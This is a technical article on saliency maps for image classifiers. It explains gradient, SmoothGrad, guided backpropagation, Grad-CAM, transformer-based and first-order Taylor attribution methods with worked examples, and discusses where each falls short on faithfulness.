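# Saliency maps for image classifiers: gradient, occlusion and first-order Taylor methods and their shared shortcomings

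## What a saliency map is and what it is meant to show

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed set of classes such as "dog" or "sailboat". A saliency map is an array with one number, called an attribution, for each pixel or region of an image. Each number should indicate how important that pixel or region was to the classifier's output for that image. Software usually displays the array as a heatmap, often with red for pixels that raised the output and blue for pixels that lowered it. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists seven names for these maps, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map.

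The term also has an older meaning in research on human vision, where a saliency map marks the parts of a picture that people look at first. Researchers check these maps against recordings of eye movements, and engineers use these maps to decide, for example, which parts of an image to compress less. A classifier's saliency map, by contrast, may be correct even if it marks a corner of the picture that no person would look at.

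Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, gives two reasons why a neural network needs this kind of analysis after training: its layers carry out a long computation that is hard to follow, and its inputs are pixels, which mean little individually. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, add that "black box" is not quite the right term, because engineers can read every parameter of a network but cannot easily use millions of parameters to explain, for example, why it mistook a cat for a dog. They read two early saliency maps as evidence that a network recognised a dog from the dog itself, but a sailboat partly from the ocean around it. If that reading is right, the network may do badly on a sailboat parked on a trailer. People hope to learn about such problems from saliency maps.

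Such maps are in regular use in medical imaging in 2026. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, study them on a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. A radiologist looking at the heatmap wants to know whether the classifier responded to the lesion or to something irrelevant. Researchers who build detectors of AI-generated images use the same maps to find out which traces in a picture lead the detector to label it as generated. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list other hoped-for uses: finding faults in training data, discovering unknown associations that scientists could then test, and identifying inputs whose change would alter an outcome. They doubt that present methods reliably serve any of these uses.

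### From an image to a class score

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, and each pixel as three numbers, called channels, for the intensities of red, green and blue. A photograph with 200 rows and 200 columns therefore has 200 × 200 × 3 = 120,000 numbers, which one can write as a list x₁, x₂, …, x_d. Most maps show one number per pixel, so a method that gives each channel an attribution also needs a rule for merging the three into one.

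The network passes this list through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a set of weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the final outputs match the labels on the training images. The last layer has one neuron for each class, whose output is the class score, or logit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced gradient saliency maps for such networks. Its network was trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, so it computes 1,000 scores for every photograph. The highest-scoring class was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images. Saliency maps are equally valid for wrong answers, and often more useful for them.

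A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If S_c is the score of class c, its probability is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where the sum runs over all classes k. The probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Each one depends on every score, and this matters for explanations. Take two classes with scores 2 and 1: the first class gets a probability of about 0.73. Lower the other class's score to 0 and the first class rises to about 0.88, although its own score has not moved. A pixel can therefore raise the probability of "dog" purely by counting against "cat". Simonyan and colleagues worked with scores for this reason when they generated images to maximise a class, and they defined their saliency map on the score as well. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, prefer probabilities for their measurements, since probabilities are bounded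 and closer to what the classifier finally outputs. Two maps of the same image can differ for no other reason than this choice.

### Linear models, gradients and ReLUs

The simplest possible classifier is a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

Rudner and Toner describe a model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. If the weight on age is much larger than the weight on schooling, they write, the model treats age as the more important determinant. But recording age in months instead of years would divide its weight by twelve without changing any prediction. A weight gives the change in output per unit of input, and whether that measures importance depends on what one wants to know.

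The gradient extends the idea of a weight to nonlinear models. It consists of the rates ∂S/∂x_i at which the class score S changes as each input value x_i changes slightly. A rate of 3 means that raising x_i by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. In a linear model the rates are the weights, which are the same for every image, but in a neural network they vary from image to image because the neurons apply nonlinear functions.

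The most important nonlinear function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its slope is 1 above zero and 0 below. A network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Close to almost any image, it behaves exactly like a linear model, but further away a unit switches on or off and a different linear model applies.

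A constructed example, small enough to check by hand, has all of these parts. An "image" consists of two patches with brightness a = 1 and b = 0.2, and the classifier computes a single score:

S = max(0, a + b − 0.5) = max(0, 0.7) = 0.7.

Both weights are 1 and the bias is −0.5, so after the ReLU the score is the patches' combined brightness minus 0.5, or zero if the combined brightness is below 0.5. The classifier weights the patches equally, but one is five times as bright as the other. Knowing the whole formula doesn't settle whether the bright patch is more important than the dim one, because "important" can mean several things.

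### Three questions about a pixel

| Question | What the number measures | Method family |
|---|---|---|
| How sensitive is the score to a small change in this pixel? | A rate of change | Gradient methods |
| How much of the score is this pixel's share? | A portion of the score, with the portions adding up to the whole, at least approximately | First-order Taylor methods, such as gradient times input |
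| What happens if this region is removed? | The difference between the score before and after | Occlusion (obfuscation) methods |

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* by Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) uses a finance example to distinguish how sensitive an output is to an input from how much of the output that input accounts for. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. Someone with a spare dollar should put it into x₂, since C is about ten times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁. Suppose they have already invested $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂. The first investment then accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. (The paper misprints the $10,000 as $1,000, which does not fit its own total of $115,000.) Both rankings are correct,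 although x₂ comes first by sensitivity and x₁ by share of the final capital.

Removing the second investment gives the same result here, since the final capital falls by $10,000, exactly its share. Ancona and colleagues proved that for any linear model, gradient times input, removing one input at a time and three related methods all give the same numbers, provided that zero means "nothing there". In a nonlinear model the methods can disagree, even if the only nonlinearity is a single ReLU.

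*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the contrast with a car detector. Sensitivity concerns what would make an image more or less of a car, while dividing the score into shares concerns what makes it a car in the first place. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) discusses a photograph of a scooter in which the empty street in the background came out as highly sensitive, although it is no evidence of a scooter. The paper explains that drawing motorbike-like shapes on the street would raise the score. Someone who expects a sensitivity map to outline the scooter will take the highlighted street for noise or a fault in the classifier, when the map may correctly show where changes would affect the score.

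Such mix-ups are likely because papers use "saliency" to mean different things. Simonyan and colleagues use it for the size of the gradient. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), on text classifiers, calls that quantity sensitivity and keeps "saliency" for an input's effect on the prediction, which it measures with gradient times input, among other methods. Montavon and colleagues use "saliency" in one passage for the input value itself. The survey *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) classes gradients as "local sensitivity methods", an unambiguous term.

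Shares and removal effects, unlike sensitivity, also require a reference image, often black, grey or blurred, to represent the absence of whatever the method is measuring. A pixel's share is its portion of the difference from that reference, and removing a region means putting something in its place. Users must also choose the class to explain. Elisha and colleagues point out that "why husky?", "why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "why dog?" call for different maps of the same photograph. Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog. Most methods produce a map for one class at a time, so a reader who has a comparison in mind can easily misread it.

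### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. They were writing about language models, but the distinction also applies to image classifiers. Poolpol and colleagues require a faithful map to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A heatmap that precisely covers a tumour is plausible, but it is unfaithful if altering the tumour's pixels barely changes the classifier's output.

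A saliency map can help people make decisions without showing how the model reached its output, so testing whether it helps them does not establish that it matches the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented explanation system for text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users come to trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve. Expert opinion cannot establish a match either, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

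The chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example using a real photograph of a dog with a book. The network's top prediction was "greyhound", at 35%. Two methods highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. Another highlighted only the book, which the chapter says "makes no sense at all". That is a fair judgment of the map's plausibility, but it doesn't establish whether the network responded to the book. The chapter acknowledges that there is no ground truth to check the maps against.

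Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on the question it is used to answer. A correctly computed gradient is an exact fact about the classifier, and it is unfaithful only when read as something else, such as a share of the score or the effect of removing an object. Calling a method "unfaithful" therefore means little without specifying the question. Jacovi and Goldberg object to such verdicts for a different reason, which is that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find a counterexample. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, but leave open how to measure it.

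### Features a classifier uses and features that carry information

A saliency map can be faithful to the model and still mislead a reader about the world. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021; XAI stands for explainable AI) distinguishes two senses in which a feature can be important: it can influence the model's decision, or it can be statistically related to the true class (the target). A good classifier may use features that carry no information about the class.

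Haufe and colleagues imagine a disease that is associated with high blood pressure but not with age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age then influences the output even though it carries no information about the disease by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting and weather could be suppressor variables in photographs.

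The simplest formal case has two inputs. Let Y be the true answer and D a disturbance unrelated to it. The first input is Y − D and the second is D. The best linear model gives each input a weight of 1, so its output is exactly Y. For example, suppose D is the dimness of a room. The first input is a patch of the object, which looks darker in a dim room, and the second is a patch of bare wall that records the dimness. With Y = 1 and D = 0.3, the inputs are 0.7 and 0.3 and the output is 1. A map that is faithful to this computation has to mark the wall, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that walls help to tell the classes apart.

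Dimming the room until D = 0.5 changes both inputs to 0.5 and leaves the output at 1. Editing only the wall patch in the image file from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the output to 1.2. So the output depends on the wall pixels but not on the light in the room, and Haufe and colleagues take cases like this as a reason to doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning. Gradient and occlusion methods in effect edit the file, so they measure how the output depends on pixels.

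*Scrutinizing XAI* concludes that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. This rule suits a scientist looking for signs of a disease. It doesn't suit an engineer who wants to know what could break the classifier, because it would leave a background wall off the map even though a poster on that wall would be enough to make the output wrong.

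## How gradient maps are computed and what they measure

A gradient map shows how sensitive a class score is to each pixel of one particular image. The standard recipe comes from Simonyan and colleagues, and it needs only one pass forward through the network and one pass back:

1. Choose a class c. Simonyan and colleagues mapped the highest-scoring class, but any class will do.
2. Run the image forward through the network and record the output of every neuron.
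3. Starting from the class score S_c, work backwards layer by layer to find the derivative of S_c with respect to every neuron's output, and finally with respect to every channel of every pixel.
4. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
5. For each pixel, keep the largest of its three values.

As a formula, the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j is

M_ij = max_k |∂S_c/∂x_ijk|,

where k runs over the red, green and blue channels.

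The backward pass uses backpropagation. Training uses the same algorithm to work out how to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed. At a weighted sum, the backward pass multiplies the derivative by the weight. At a ReLU, it leaves the derivative unchanged if the unit's input was positive and sets it to zero otherwise. If a pixel influences the score along several paths through the network, its derivative is the sum of the contributions from each path.

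If a pixel's derivatives are 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, the map shows only the largest absolute value, 0.5. It doesn't show that this value came from the green channel or that less green would raise the score.

Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value because they want to find the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, regardless of the direction of the change. Ancona and colleagues left these maps out of their comparison of methods because the absolute value hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class. A signed derivative doesn't always show this either. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a ball. The derivatives on a white ball against a dark background would be positive, because brightening the ball raises the score for "ball", while those on a dark ball against a bright background would be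 negative, even though both balls are equally good evidence for the class. The sign is informative for a set of handwritten digits that are always white, but on ordinary photographs Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures without it.

### Scores, probabilities and an earlier use of the gradient

Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the class score to keep the other classes out of the result. When they generated images to maximise the probability instead, the pictures were less distinct. The derivative of the probability shows how other classes would enter a saliency map. With only two classes, it is

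∂P₁/∂x = P₁(1 − P₁) × (∂S₁/∂x − ∂S₂/∂x).

The bracket mixes the two classes, so a pixel that affects only the score for "cat" appears on the map for "dog". The factor in front shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain, from about 0.20 at a probability of 0.73 to about 0.01 at 0.99. Within one image this factor only rescales the map, but it makes its values hard to compare between images.

The idea of explaining a single decision by a gradient predates Simonyan and colleagues, who credit it to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009; published in a journal in 2010). Baehrens and colleagues differentiated the class probability and kept the signs. In one example, a classifier separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species by four measurements. The gradients pointed in opposite directions for the two relatives because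 *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. Absolute values alone would have shown petal size as important for both relatives and hidden this difference.

For classifiers that output a label but no probability, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a second, smooth classifier to imitate the first and took the gradient of the second. That gradient can be wrong about the original classifier wherever the imitation is poor. Neural networks don't require a second classifier, because backpropagation gives the exact derivative.

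### Locating objects without location labels

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the 2013 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly image recognition competition. In its localisation task, a program names up to five classes for a photograph and draws a box around the object for each. Their network had been trained only on class labels, not boxes. Its top-5 error on the test images was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on object locations. The group's own entry from the year before had used location labels and did worse, with an error of 50.0% on the same dataset.

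This is impressive for a method not designed to find objects, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness because the boxes did not come from the saliency map alone. Simonyan and colleagues expected the map to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they took the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the lowest 30% as samples of the background. A separate program then divided the photograph by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece. That program can outline a whole dog from a few highlighted pixels on its nose.

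The test also compares the map with the object, whereas faithfulness depends on how well the map reflects the classifier. If a network recognises sailboats partly from the ocean, as Rudner and Toner suspected in their example, a faithful map must mark some water, and this will lower its score on the localisation test. A map can also score well without any connection to the classifier. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a fixed bell-shaped blob, drawn without looking at the image, on datasets of large, centred objects. The blob scored close to the maximum on the Pointing Game, which checks whether the map's highest point falls on the object, and it beat most real methods on another localisation measure.

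### The same gradient for different images

In the example with two patches, S = max(0, a + b − 0.5), with a = 1 and b = 0.2. The ReLU's input is 0.7, which is positive, and both weights are 1, so the gradient is (1, 1). A heatmap of the gradient would show both patches in the same shade, although a is five times as bright as b.

The map correctly describes sensitivity, since brightening either patch by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01. But it would be the same if b were black or if the two patches were swapped, because all images with a combined brightness above 0.5 get the same map.

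Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, object that a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so the gradient cannot indicate which parts of a given image were salient. Simonyan and colleagues had used the same linear model to motivate their method, arguing that the size of a weight shows how important the pixel is for the class. These claims are compatible, because a weight can show how much a pixel matters to a class in general without showing what mattered in one photograph.

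Fong and Vedaldi think that the nonlinearity of neural networks reduces this problem but does not remove it, and that the problem could explain why gradient maps are diffuse, with strong responses where a person sees nothing relevant. They trace the problem to the fact that a derivative describes what happens if a pixel moves in any direction, including towards values that have nothing to do with the picture. Someone who wants to know what a region contributed usually has in mind the effect of deleting it. If one instead fades a pixel towards zero, the relevant derivative becomes the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value, which is a first-order Taylor estimate of the pixel's contribution.

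### Saturation

A gradient can also be zero for pixels that matter a great deal. Take a classifier with the score

S = min(1, a + b),

and an image in which both patches are fully bright, a = b = 1. Their combined brightness is 2, but the score cannot exceed 1. Darkening one patch slightly, say from 1 to 0.99, leaves the score at 1, so both derivatives are zero and the map is blank. Yet blanking both patches takes the score from 1 to 0. Everything that the score responds to is in those two patches.

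This state is called saturation. An ordinary network can produce it, because min(1, a + b) equals 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), which is a single ReLU with added weights and biases. At a = b = 1 the ReLU's input is −1, so its output and derivative are both zero. In a photograph, the same could happen if a dog's ears, muzzle and fur were each enough to push a unit to its limit. Smilkov and colleagues describe such a feature as having a strong effect globally but a small derivative locally. A blank area on a gradient map may therefore mean either that the classifier doesn't use the area or that the area contains more than enough evidence for the class.

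Probabilities also saturate, since they cannot rise above 1. Baehrens and colleagues noted that their explanation becomes zero wherever the probability is completely flat. Taking the gradient of the score instead of the probability avoids saturation at the softmax, but not inside the network.

One remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual one. On the straight path from a black image to a = b = 1, the derivative for each patch is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. This recovers the importance that the gradient at the actual image misses, but it requires choosing a reference image.

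### Noisy maps and SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps of photographs look grainy. Bright pixels are scattered over the object and the background, and only roughly follow the shapes a person would pick out. Smilkov and colleagues considered several explanations. The scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is accurate and the network uses the image in an unexpected way. Saturation might have made the derivatives of the important pixels close to zero. Or the derivatives might fluctuate so quickly between nearly identical images that their values at a single point mean little.

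Smilkov and colleagues measured how the gradient changes between nearly identical images. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with random noise too faint to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably from step to step. This is plausible for a network of ReLUs, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

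SmoothGrad averages these fluctuations out. It makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes the gradient for every copy and takes the mean:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

If a pixel's derivatives in five noisy copies are 3, −2, 4, −3 and 3, its smoothed value is their average, 1, whereas a pixel with a derivative of 3 in every copy has a smoothed value of 3. Smilkov and colleagues found that a noise level of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than about 50 copies brought little visible improvement. On 200 randomly chosen photographs, they judged the results more coherent than raw gradients or Integrated Gradients. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, a 2025 paper on how pixels in training images influence later outputs, uses the method with 5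 to 20% noise and about 50 copies.

SmoothGrad measures something slightly different from a raw gradient. The mean of the gradients equals the gradient of the mean score over all noisy copies, so a SmoothGrad map is an accurate sensitivity map of a blurred version of the classifier. It also covers a much larger neighbourhood than the one in which Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated the fluctuations, because noise of 10 to 20% is clearly visible. SmoothGrad hardly helps with saturation. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each patch brings the combined brightness below 1 in only about one copy in 5,000, so the averaged map is still practically blank.

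Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level by eye because they had no ground truth to compare against, and they conceded that the sharper maps might have some other cause. The colour scale also affects such visual comparisons. A few pixels usually have much larger derivatives than the rest, so the map may look almost black unless one caps those values. Smilkov and colleagues cap them at the 99th percentile.

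Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested whether the noise is accurate. They trained a network on small photographs after replacing the upper left corner of every training image with random pixels. The corner carried no information about the class, and the network's accuracy barely changed, but its gradient maps were still clearly non-zero there. They conclude that saliency maps can be "untruthful", and propose that noise arises because networks pass irrelevant features along instead of filtering them out.

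The experiment shows that a bright pixel need not be a useful one, but not that the map is wrong about the network. A non-zero derivative in the corner means that changing the corner would change this network's score a little. Kim and colleagues warn against concluding that all noise marks irrelevant features, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still describes the question as open.

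### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Some methods get sharper pictures by changing the backward pass. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to show which pattern in an image had activated a given neuron deep in a network. A deconvnet runs the network's layers in reverse. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that since ReLU outputs are never negative, a reconstruction of them should not be either, so they removed negative values from the backward signal at each ReLU. Simonyan and colleagues showed that, apart from this step, a deconvnet computes the gradient.

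In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two rules into guided backpropagation. It passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the signal and the ReLU's forward-pass input are both positive. The table shows what each method passes back when the ReLU's input is 2 or −2 and the signal from the layer above is 3 or −3.

| ReLU's input | Signal from above | Plain backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
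|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three methods, only plain backpropagation computes derivatives. Deconvolution passes signals back through units that were switched off and so could not have affected the score. Guided backpropagation drops signals from units that lowered the score. For a classifier with score S = max(0, a) − max(0, b), where a and b are the inputs from two patches, the gradient at a = 1 and b = 0.2 is (1, −1), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0). Its map omits the patch that counts against the class, although the score is equally sensitive to both patches.

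Springenberg and colleagues state that neither guided backpropagation nor the deconvnet yields a true gradient. They wanted a clear picture of what activates a neuron, and guided backpropagation gave a clearer one than the deconvnet, especially in networks without max-pooling (layers that keep only the largest value in each small area). Problems arise when people use these pictures to explain a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer". A map that hardly depends on the class cannot explain why the network preferred one class to another. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues cite a mathematical result that both methods partly reconstruct the input image, which has little to do with the decision. This would also explain why the maps look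 so sharp.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues gave up fine detail to get maps that differ between classes. Their method, Grad-CAM, works on convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. In late layers, the filters respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects, and the grid still shows roughly where those patterns are.

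Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. For each feature map A^k it averages the derivatives of the class score over all Z positions of the grid, which gives one weight per feature map:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij.

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

Suppose one feature map has the value 4 in its top left cell and another has the value 2 in its bottom right cell, with zeros elsewhere, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −0.5 in the bottom right. The ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0, so the finished map marks only the top left. Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because they want the map to show evidence for the class, and they found that localisation got worse without it.

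In VGG-16, the Grad-CAM map is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224 × 224 input. A map this coarse shows where the cat is but not whether its stripes or ears mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also offer Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the map and multiplies it by the output of guided backpropagation. The fine detail in the resulting images comes from guided backpropagation, which barely distinguishes one class from another.

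On VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a top-5 localisation error of 46.4%, against 51.5% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. (The match with the 46.4% from 2013 is a coincidence, as the network and test images were different.) The comparison is weak evidence of faithfulness, for the same reasons as before. A better argument for Grad-CAM comes from its predecessor, CAM, which works only for networks that average their last feature maps and feed the averages directly into the class scores. In such a network, the average of the map's cells before the ReLU equals the class score, apart from any bias, so each cell represents a definite share of the score. Grad-CAM gives the same map there, up to a constant factor. In other networks, its cells are not guaranteed to be shares of the score.

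Averaging the derivatives can also hide features that affect the score. If a feature raises the score in one half of the image and lowers it equally in the other, its average derivative is zero and Grad-CAM omits it. Poolpol and colleagues mention a variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own derivative.

### Gradient methods on vision transformers

Many image classifiers in 2026 are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches, often 196, and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of the others. The original design adds a class token, from which the last layer computes the class scores.

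Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients need no adaptation for vision transformers, because they require only derivatives. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting Grad-CAM by taking the tokens in the final block, leaving out the class token and arranging the rest in a grid, which then serves as a set of feature maps. If the scores depend on the class token alone, one has to read the tokens before the last attention step, because after it the other tokens can no longer affect the scores and their derivatives are zero.

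The same paper compares 13 methods on eight networks, most of them transformers, and finds that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for other networks. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored best on most of the networks when object locations were marked with boxes. Tests with exact object outlines showed that much of this lead arose because the box test was too easy. On transformers with global attention, small changes to the image could also alter these maps considerably. Grad-CAM failed most clearly on EfficientViT, which uses a linear form of attention that requires less computation. In the *HiLRP* experiments by Nishankar and colleagues, it located objects on this network worse than a random point would. It also gave a nearly uniform map of a photograph for which it had produced coherent maps on three other networks.

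For transformers, a simpler option is to display the attention weights themselves. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together to estimate how much each patch feeds into the class token. This calculation doesn't use a class score, so the map is the same for "cat" and "dog". Poolpol and colleagues note that attention only partly shows how information flows through the network. They list several newer methods, including Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, that weight attention by the gradient of a class score to make the maps specific to a class.

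*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) offers some evidence that this is an improvement. Its test blanks the 196 patches one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and compares how the classifier's output declines in the two orders. A larger difference means a better ranking of the patches. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.27 and AGCAM, which combines attention with gradients, scored 0.37. The paper's own method, BiCAM, which also shows evidence against a class, scored 0.38.

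Grad-ECLIP extends gradient maps beyond classifiers to CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a text, by using the matching score in place of the class score. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) recommends gradient maps for quick inspection and debugging because they need few passes through the network. It recommends altering the image and checking the output to find out what a model relies on, partly because earlier tests showed that attractive maps can fail to reflect the model's weights.

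Nishankar and colleagues argue in *HiLRP* that the values on a gradient map do not add up to the class score, so what they represent is unspecified. This criticism is too harsh for the raw gradient, which measures how fast the class score changes with each pixel. It is fair for most Grad-CAM maps, which multiply averaged gradients by activations and discard negative results.

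## How first-order Taylor maps split the class score among pixels

First-order Taylor methods multiply the gradient at each pixel by the difference between the pixel's value and a reference value, which turns a rate of change into an amount of score. One can add these amounts and compare the total with the score.

### The expansion and its remainder

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by the straight line that touches its graph at one point or, with many inputs, by a flat surface. For a class score S, an image x and a reference image r, it reads

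S(x) ≈ S(r) + Σ_i (x_i − r_i) ∂S/∂x_i.

Each term of the sum becomes the attribution of one channel. The two sides differ by a remainder made up of higher-order terms, most of which involve several pixels at once. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) leaves these terms out because they are hard to divide among the pixels involved.

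Expanding around the reference r uses the derivatives at r. Expanding around the image x to estimate the score at r gives the same formula after rearranging, but with the derivatives at x. For a linear model, both expansions give the same result.

If r is a black image stored as zeros and the derivatives are evaluated at the image being classified, each term reduces to x_i × ∂S/∂x_i, which is gradient times input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe it as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Both papers add up the three channels to get one number per pixel. This preserves the total, unlike taking the largest absolute value, as is done for gradient maps.

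In the running example, the score is S = max(0, a + b − 0.5) with a = 1 and b = 0.2, and the gradient is (1, 1). Gradient times input therefore assigns the patches 1 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2. But the score rises by only 0.7, from 0 for the black image to 0.7 for the actual image, so the neglected remainder is −0.5. It arises because the formula a + b − 0.5, which holds at the actual image, would give −0.5 for the black image, whereas the ReLU keeps that score at 0. Taking the derivatives at the black image doesn't help, because the ReLU is off there. Both derivatives are zero, and the map attributes none of the 0.7 to either patch.

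The same kind of mismatch occurs in any ReLU network with biases. Close to the image, the score S equals Σ w_i x_i + c, where the w_i are the components of the gradient and c is a constant that comes from the biases. Gradient times input therefore adds up to S − c instead of S.

Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, argue that the linear approximation is adequate for many images but misleading for others. For one photograph of two dogs, the network gave "English springer" 99.98% and "Border collie" 0.01%. Maps based on the gradient at the original photograph marked both dogs for both classes. They then changed the photograph in small steps, blurring pixels with small gradients and adjusting the others to favour the chosen class, and recomputed the gradient after each step. The new maps marked the front dog for "English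 springer" and the back dog for "Border collie". They judged by eye that maps made this way were more sensible, and the maps partly describe how the network responds to altered photographs. But reusing the first gradient at every step would give an ordinary linear map, so the difference between the two kinds of map shows that the gradient at one image can be a poor guide even to moderately different images.

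### Root points and layer-wise relevance propagation

The reference can also be an image whose score is zero, instead of a black one. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) consider classifiers whose score is positive if an object is present and negative if it is absent. A score of zero then marks maximal uncertainty, and they call an image with that score a root point. If the reference is a root point, S(r) is zero and drops out of the expansion, so the shares alone approximate the score. The root should be close to the image to keep the remainder small. Bach and colleagues take the derivatives at the root because the gradient at the image does not necessarily point towards a nearby root.

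One way to find a root is to take a second image whose score has the opposite sign and search along the line between the two. Montavon and colleagues describe a search for the nearest root, which is slow and may fail. Their ideal root is a photograph of a building in which the building is blurred but the trees and sky are unchanged. The nearest root of a real network may look nothing like this, since tiny, carefully designed changes that a person can't see can often change a network's output.

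The idea also works poorly for a network with 1,000 class scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, but it moves every root. Shrikumar and colleagues propose subtracting from each weight in the last layer the average of the corresponding weights over all classes. A feature that contributes equally to every class then gets a share of zero.

Bach and colleagues' main method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), needs no root point. It passes the class score back through the network as a quantity called relevance:

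1. Run the image through the network and record every neuron's output a_i.
2. Give the output neuron for the chosen class a relevance equal to its score.
3. Divide each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input supplied, which is its output times the connecting weight.
4. Add up what each lower neuron receives from all the neurons it feeds, and repeat until the pixels are reached.

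In symbols, neuron i receives

R_i = Σ_k R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk,

where k runs over the neurons that i feeds and h over all the inputs of k. The total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

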